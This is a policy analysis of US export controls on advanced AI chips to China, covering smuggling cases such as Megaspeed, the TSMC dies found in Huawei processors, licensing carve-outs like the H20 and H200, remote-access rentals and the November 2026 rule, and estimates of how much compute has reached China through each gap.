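That month, another minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that Singapore enforces multilaterally agreed export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. He said Singapore still expected companies to take those unilateral rules into account and would not tolerate firms using their link with Singapore to evade them by deception. He added that Nvidia physically delivered less than 1 percent of its sales to Singapore, although it billed a far larger share there.

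The United States did not build its chip controls through Wassenaar, so it has no common commitment to point to when it asks Singapore to act, and Singapore can use its own discretion. A trader who resells servers to China may break American law without breaking Singapore's, as long as they lie to no one in Singapore. Singapore's view is reasonable, since few governments would agree to enforce rules that another country can set and change alone.

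### Megaspeed and Nvidia's checks

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents out computing capacity for training AI models. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

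Since 2024, US officials have been examining whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said the Justice Department was now leading a criminal investigation. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Singapore's own inquiry also continues. *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a related espionage investigation and China's response that the spying claims are "groundless".

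On 23 November the US government announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The listing covers all items subject to US export rules, and BIS will refuse licences by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place.

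BIS can list a firm if it has reasonable cause to believe the firm poses a risk, a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has said it complies with all applicable American and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The listing also came late, banning new sales about two years after the American inquiry began. It cannot bring back chips that Megaspeed already has. Faisal, citing Reuters, notes that these were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. Washington and Beijing had agreed a trade truce around then, so diplomacy may have contributed to the pause, though the timing alone does not prove it.

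Nvidia has consistently defended its checks. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the company's largest systems were too heavy to smuggle easily. According to American prosecutors, $510 million of Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips had gone to China in the preceding weeks. Huang may well have been unaware of this, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and learns about the final customers indirectly.

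Nvidia told The New York Times in 2025 that it had looked into Megaspeed and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. A seller's visit is some evidence, especially if the chips are running in a data centre, but it has the same weakness as Super Micro's audit if the customer prepares for it. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in clearing one of its biggest buyers.

By late 2026 the US Congress wanted a fuller account. According to EconoTimes, lawmakers had scheduled Huang for a House session on 1 December and a Senate hearing on 3 December, and on 30 November Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to both him and the board. This could help with the problem alleged at Super Micro, since a sales executive would find it harder to overrule an officer who reports to the board.

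Investigators have not published the facts needed to tell which gap in the controls the Megaspeed case shows. If the company sent chips to China, that was diversion, and Nvidia's incentives and Singapore's limited role both contributed. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers had only remote access, the leak may have been lawful under a licensing carve-out.

### The chips TSMC made for a Huawei design

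Huawei got a large number of advanced chips from Taiwan without anyone smuggling a finished Nvidia product. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing.

TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. The public record supports the match between the dies, but no court has tested the account of how dies ordered by Sophgo reached Huawei.

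CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies in one processor, so two million would be enough for a million processors, or 750,000 if a quarter failed during assembly. On paper, each processor is roughly four fifths as fast as an Nvidia H100, so 750,000 would match about 600,000 H100s. Huawei's weaker software would reduce this in practice.

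TSMC's checks on customers were more likely too weak than deliberately relaxed for profit, because the company depends on its American suppliers. A contract manufacturer receives a design and a customer's name, and may not know who will finally use the chip. The control named a forbidden buyer, but a listed buyer can look for another company to place the order.

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that presumes a chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless its designer or packager is on an approved list, or the chip meets other conditions, such as having a limited number of transistors. A manufacturer can no longer rely on the customer's description alone. The rule closes this path better than adding another company to the Entity List would.

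### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody counts smuggled chips, and the prosecutions reveal only the schemes investigators found. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies heavily on press reports of individual deals and on judgements about how much trade goes unreported. The range is so wide that the median is only a rough guide.

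A comparison with lawful sales gives an idea of what these numbers would mean. Analysts believe that Nvidia sold China roughly a million H20 chips in 2024, a model it had weakened to comply with US rules. An H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's raw processing speed, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. If all the smuggled chips were H100s, smuggling's share of the two supplies combined was

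140,000 ÷ (140,000 + 150,000) ≈ 48 percent

at the median. With 10,000 smuggled chips the share would be 6 percent, and with 300,000 it would be 67 percent. Smuggling's share of all China's compute must be lower, because the calculation leaves out Huawei's processors and the chips that Chinese firms bought before the controls. The calculation also undervalues the H20, which moves data quickly and therefore runs finished AI models better than its processing speed suggests.

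The criminal cases make the median estimate look plausible. If prosecutors are right, one scheme moved 8,000 to 18,000 chips in a few weeks of 2025, and a handful of similar schemes could reach 140,000 in a year. But those weeks may have been exceptional, and the Tampa group took about four months to move 400 chips. Smuggling probably supplied China with at least tens of thousands of chips a year.

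On these estimates, the dies TSMC made for one suspect customer had about four times the total processing speed of the chips smuggled in 2024, taking the median estimate for smuggling. That customer may therefore have added more to China's compute than all the middlemen in Southeast Asia did that year.

### Who checks

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and 500 to 600 staff for all its work, from machine tools to nuclear parts. Company-1's alleged purchases from Super Micro came to about 13 times that budget. Congress raised the agency's funding to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026.

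BIS has even fewer staff along the diversion route. According to the Center for a New American Security, it had one export control officer in 2025 for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer needs the host government's cooperation to visit a warehouse, and must return to check whether the chips have moved. Electronic tracking could replace some of these visits.

More staff would increase the chance of catching a smuggler, but they would usually get involved only after the chips had left the United States. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to add a check before export. It announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, EconoTimes reported.

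Under this rule, a licensing officer would have to review a company like Company-1 before it received its first server. The company could still submit false documents, and the officer would have to assess them from Washington. The rule also adds applications from five countries to the same small agency's workload, and smugglers can go through a country the rule doesn't cover.

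## What access to AI chips do the rules themselves allow?

While smugglers had to lie about where their chips were going, other Chinese buyers used advanced American chips legally. Some bought chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below a limit in the rules, some bought chip models that Washington had agreed to license, and some rented chips located in other countries. BIS tightened the rules on rentals in November 2026.

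### A slower link

The October 2022 controls applied to a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for what is now called total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

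Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the controls began, Nvidia announced the A800, the same chip with the link cut to 400. It later slowed the link on the faster H100 to make the H800. The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the processing limit, but China could buy it without a licence because its link was below the 600 limit.

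BIS came to believe that these chips gave China "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS had put too much weight on link speed and underestimated how far developers could get by using many weaker chips together. Manufacturers could also understate a chip's link speed or sell chips that let the buyer change it later.

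The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers reserved part of each chip's processing capacity to manage traffic between chips, which made up for some of the lost speed.

Nvidia had broken no rule. Exporters need published limits to know what they may sell, but chip designers can use those same limits to design chips that fall just within them. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could still use it for AI, she would control the new chip the next day.

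### The 2023 revision

By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already revised the 2022 rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stopped using link speed to identify restricted chips, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its link was. To stop sellers from splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones, BIS also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

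Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its two scores are

148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 fell just below the lowest limits that could have covered it, which were a TPP of 2,400 and, for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, a density of 3.2.

The new test ignored memory speed. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A language model has to read its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can produce at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user, and an H100 about 48. The H100 is still far better for training, and it serves many users at once more efficiently. But the million or so H20s that Nvidia sold to China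 in 2024 were well suited to running trained models.

The revision also closed a route through foreign subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a new worldwide licence requirement for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary now needed a licence to buy restricted chips, but a Malaysian firm could still buy them and rent them to the Chinese firm.

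### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers that BIS considered low-risk. It was a more elaborate version of the four country tiers used for computer exports in the 1990s.

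Companies from the United States and 18 close partners would have had the easiest access. BIS gave most other countries a default allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A small buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without reducing its country's allowance. Large data-centre operators could apply for trusted status. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a trusted American or allied operator could have built data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation.

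The rule also covered renting chips. JD Supra describes certifications that mentioned access to computing infrastructure as a service. For shipments of more than 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS was to receive the certification before the first export.

American chip companies and many allied governments objected. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 partners, so Poland, a NATO ally, faced a limit that Germany did not. Critics also argued that countries denied American chips would eventually buy Chinese ones, though China had few advanced chips to spare for export in early 2025, so the danger of losing customers to Huawei was probably still some years away. Supporters replied that a control covering only China and a few other countries lets smugglers and rental companies set up almost anywhere else.

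In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took a year and a half.

The announcement also created an accidental gap. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries to another section of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, a seller could argue that the requirement for subsidiaries had lapsed with it. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.

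The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rejected this reading in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, saying the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. But it let genuine data-centre operators keep using, for now, any chips they already had that should have had a licence, including chips bought by exploiting the confusion.

### Licensed sales of the H20 and H200

In April 2025, 16 months after Raimondo's warning, the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

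Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Developers write their programs with Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another maker's chips takes time and money. On this view, each H20 sold in China takes a customer from Huawei, and the revenue helps Nvidia pay for its next chip.

The argument from dependence works only if the buyer's government lets the dependence develop. The Chinese government instead questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. At roughly $12,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 chips, compared with about 250,000 in an average quarter of 2024.

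In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, or 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and more memory than the H100. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) switched from presuming it would refuse licences for such chips to reviewing applications case by case. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

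The government chose the new limits to fit chips already on sale, whereas in 2022 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the government's limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as an example along with the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new ceiling.

According to Baker McKenzie, the policy's conditions included certification of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an independent American laboratory, and checks on customers and remote users. For each product, an exporter could ship China at most half the total TPP it shipped to American customers. If Americans bought a million H200s, Chinese firms could get up to 500,000, which together have about as much processing power as 3.3 million H20s.

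The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting H200s for use in Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. The exporter could meet all the conditions and still not know how the buyer used the chips, because a laboratory in the United States tests them before export.

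BIS justified the change as necessary to preserve American leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* accepts that commercial competitiveness trades off against security, but warns that H200 sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have and help it build better models. The strongest argument for the sales is that a regular licensed supply makes smuggling less profitable, but this is a weak reason to sell large quantities, because every licensed chip adds to China's compute and only some replace smuggled ones.

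### Why renting was legal

Remote access was legal because the chips were not transferred to the customer or sent to the customer's country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. BIS repeated this in 2014, when few people thought of rented computers as a way to build strategically important AI.

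Chinese companies began using this access early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to A100s through third parties. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought the chips, and everyone involved appeared to have acted legally.

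BIS set out one important limit in May 2025, when it warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider serving an ordinary commercial developer seldom had such knowledge.

For Washington, renting out chips has an advantage over selling them, because the owner can cut off a customer's access but nobody can take back a chip sold to Shanghai. The rent also goes to companies that buy American chips, and often to American cloud companies. But a customer can download a trained model in hours and keep it after the rental ends. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access a path of least resistance for firms that cannot buy the chips.

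### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

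The rule leaves the old position on cloud computing largely in place and controls the supply of chips instead. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This applies wherever the data centre is. BIS will decide applications case by case.

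Suppose a Malaysian company wants to install 1,000 H100s in Johor and rent them all to a Chinese developer. The supplier needs a licence because the tenant is Chinese. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to five countries (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) because of the risk of diversion, so the supplier would need one even if every tenant were Malaysian.

If an American cloud company built the same data centre, the country requirement would not apply as long as someone in the supply chain filed the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. The tenant-based requirement would still apply. If the Malaysian company built in Norway instead, it would face only the tenant-based requirement.

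The rule still applies if the Malaysian company finds its Chinese tenant after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a later change of use also needs a licence, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

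### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the number of H100s that reach the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

For a chip that works at several bit lengths, the rules use the bit length that gives the highest TPP. Nvidia rates its B300 at up to about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. It takes only 200 of these chips to reach the threshold.

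| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 25 |

The threshold allows different amounts of training on different chips. Developers use 4-bit operations more for running models than for training them, and at 16 bits a B300 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100. A tenant with 200 B300s therefore has about as much 16-bit computing power as one with 455 H100s.

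The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so a tenant just below the threshold cannot compete with the leading American laboratories in the size of a training run. It can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 760 chips of the same processing speed that would take

2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours

or about five months. This counts only the final training run and leaves out the experiments that came before it. If developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing, a fixed threshold will allow better models each year.

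### Why linked data centres count together

A limit on each building would be easy to avoid. An operator with 3,000 H100s could put 750 in each of four data centres. Each centre would have 11.9 million TPP, just below the threshold, but a tenant using all four over a fast network would have 47 million. Computer buyers in the 1990s avoided limits in the same way, by linking machines that each fell below them.

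The rule therefore counts the total a tenant receives across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

A tenant could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies, because the rule adds up only linked facilities. Training one large model across them would be slow, because the chips would have to exchange results over ordinary connections. But developers also run many separate experiments and serve finished models to users, and they could easily split that work among the five companies. To close this gap, BIS would have to add up each tenant's rentals across all suppliers, and no single supplier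 has the information to do that.

### The exceptions

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, because BIS believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also spares Chinese shopping and social media companies that serve customers outside China and want their computers near those customers.

Its weakness is that the same chips can do both jobs. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and is also among China's leading developers of language models. A data centre that rents chips to ByteDance for recommending videos would have to check that the company did not also use them to train a chatbot. The operator can see how heavily the chips are being used, but cannot necessarily tell which task they are running.

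The rule exempts American buyers on the theory that Washington can more easily supervise and punish a company based in the United States. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, because a Malaysian competitor must wait for a licence to buy the same chips. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres. Days before BIS issued the rule, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips. Such a law could help American enforcement. Washington has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

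The rule appears not to cover data centres in the United States, because it applies to exports and to later movements or changes of use abroad. A chip in Virginia is not exported when someone in Beijing rents it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says would give BIS authority over remote access. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that limits of this kind would probably slow AI development in the United States too. American cloud companies would have to check their foreign customers more closely and could lose some to foreign competitors.

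### Ninety days for existing tenants

Data centres that already provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one after that "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but much less so for one that has all the chips it needs.

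The delay gives operators time to apply and spares customers a sudden loss of service. It is also longer than DeepSeek's training run for V3, so a Chinese tenant with a large cluster could finish training a model before the deadline and take it back to China.

Morrison Foerster also say the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals were legal. An operator that relied on BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 has a fair defence. But if BIS treats past rentals as violations, operators may hesitate to apply for a licence, since by applying they would disclose those rentals to BIS.

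The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Commerce Department was "scrambling" to look tough after press accounts that it had ignored smuggling. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. How far it closes them will depend on which licences BIS grants. The rule contains no presumption of refusal for data centres with Chinese tenants, so BIS could approve most of the rentals it can now block.

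## Which gap is a multilateral compute regime most exposed to?

Which gap matters most depends on whether China is the regime's target or one of its members. In a denial regime, the United States and its allies would extend the present chip controls to withhold compute from China. In a mutual-restraint regime, China and the United States would both limit their own AI development and let others verify those limits. Neither regime fully exists, since today's controls are mostly American rules with some allied support.

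### Who wants which regime

Most supporters of denial want democracies to stay ahead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits democracies' large lead in compute to their innovation and to American export controls. Anthropic is an American AI developer, so it would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against loosening the controls. It estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

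Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint, because developers such as DeepSeek keep finding ways to do more with less computing. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, American chips that the rules had let China buy, so its success is partly evidence of a leak. The paper's stronger argument is that Washington's changes of policy make it hard for allies to plan.

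Supporters of mutual restraint tend to worry more about losing control of AI than about who leads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the most detailed plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those above 10²². It would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. It would also use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and so would need its own denial regime for countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

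Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants elements of both. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement of AI models, first through agreement among companies in democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the last step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

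China may not accept that combination. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if Washington would relax the pressure in return for a deal, which a supporter of permanent denial would not want.

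### How AI chips differ from milling machines

Eight milling machines were enough to supply a Leningrad shipyard for years, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The 400 chips that the Tampa group allegedly took four months to move would make little difference to China, so a leak of compute has to be large or constantly repeated to matter.

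Small leaks can still add up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the processing power of about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That was roughly as much processing power as the American developer xAI had at the time.

Chips are also much easier to resell than a machine weighing over 100 tonnes. Reporters in 2024 found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips in China, and one dealer said companies bought 200 or 300 at a time. Selling them is legal there, so smugglers only have to evade authorities in the exporting and transit countries. But small sales scatter the chips among many owners, which is a disadvantage for China, and Nvidia won't service a smuggled cluster.

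Compute loses value quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is more than the entire world had at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's stock at that point, which implies a total of 22 million. Even if nobody but Nvidia added to it, a year later their share would be

660,000 ÷ (22 million + 23 million) ≈ 1.5 percent

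Chips lose their value quickly, so a smuggler has to keep bringing in new ones. Chipmaking machines hold their value better because a factory can use them to produce new chips every year.

The supply chain is also far more concentrated than the one for machine tools. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory AI chips need. A handful of governments could therefore control nearly all new compute, but one of them could also undo much of that control by itself.

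AI developers can also rent chips abroad, which no shipyard could do with a milling machine.

### What China can make for itself

Closing the gaps would achieve little if Chinese factories could supply all the chips that Chinese developers wanted. They may seem close to doing so when measured by number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, citing the market researcher IDC, reports that Chinese firms supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41 percent.

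Chinese companies are much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip does about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's software is also weaker. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete the run, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

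The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei makes that year would use Chinese HBM, and half of the total would use slower memory.

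Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its next processor forward by nine months, to early 2027. But Huawei would still need enough memory to build the processor in large numbers, and an earlier design does not provide it.

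Until about 2028, outside supply is therefore too small to make a denial regime pointless, but it could be substantial by 2030. Its growth rate depends partly on the regime itself. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes China's inability to make AI chips at scale to US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

### How much has come through each gap

Three tests help compare the gaps: how much compute could get through, whether anyone would notice, and whether closing the gap needs the consent of those who profit from it. The best figures on quantity come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the policy newsletter ChinaTalk published before BIS restricted remote access.

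| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, an eighth of the world's compute. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models would need, is nearly the same. The figure for remote access is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would disclose it.

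About 400,000 of the legally purchased H100-equivalents came from chips such as the H800 and H20 that fell below the limits. Including remote access, Chinese developers got about 1.4 million H100-equivalents through licensing carve-outs, half of the total.

The table understates unlawful leaks because some of the "Chinese" chips contain dies that TSMC made for a Huawei design. On paper, those dies are equivalent to up to 600,000 H100s. Adding that upper figure to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling gives nearly 1.3 million. The past quantities from carve-outs and unlawful sales are therefore too close, and too uncertain, to show by themselves which is the bigger problem.

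### The ranking for a denial regime

Firm incentives help create the other gaps, which is the strongest argument for putting them first. The industry's forecasts helped raise the computer limit in 2002, Nvidia designed chips to fit within later limits, and ASML has argued against the MATCH Act. Smuggling is also hard to detect. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of it, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

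Some signs of smuggling appear only later, in trade data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

The best objection is that smuggling is difficult to expand. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers can supply. That much smuggling would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Governments can also stop smugglers without their consent, though they need help from transit countries. Lobbying matters only when a government gives way, so its effects appear in the other two gaps.

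National discretion could let through the most compute. In Epoch AI's projection for 2028, Nvidia makes nearly 100 million H100-equivalents and Huawei about one million. Nvidia's advantage has two parts: it has 11 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte of it. If Huawei could buy as much HBM as Nvidia, only the ninefold difference would remain, and Huawei could make

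100 million ÷ 9 ≈ 11 million H100-equivalents a year

provided that Chinese factories could also make enough processors. This is an extreme case, but even a tenth as much foreign HBM would roughly double Huawei's output. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, and Seoul has no matching controls of its own. If Washington relaxed its rules, a decision in Seoul could give China more compute in a year than smugglers have delivered so far.

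The list of restricted goods also tends to grow, which gives allies more reasons to stop cooperating. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how American officials in the 1970s moved from controlling products to controlling the know-how behind them. An influential 1976 report argued that even commercial computers should be controlled, because using them improved the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. AI chips have at least as many civilian uses as those computers did, so it would be just as easy to argue for controlling weaker chips, then cloud services, then older chipmaking machines. Each addition would cost allied firms more sales and improve security less than the one before.

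However, only a few governments matter, and outsiders can usually see what they are doing. ASML, for example, reports its sales to China in its accounts. The Dutch government has never allowed an EUV machine to be exported there, and Washington has leverage over most of the firms involved because they use American suppliers. Members have held back the most important goods better than CoCom's record would suggest.

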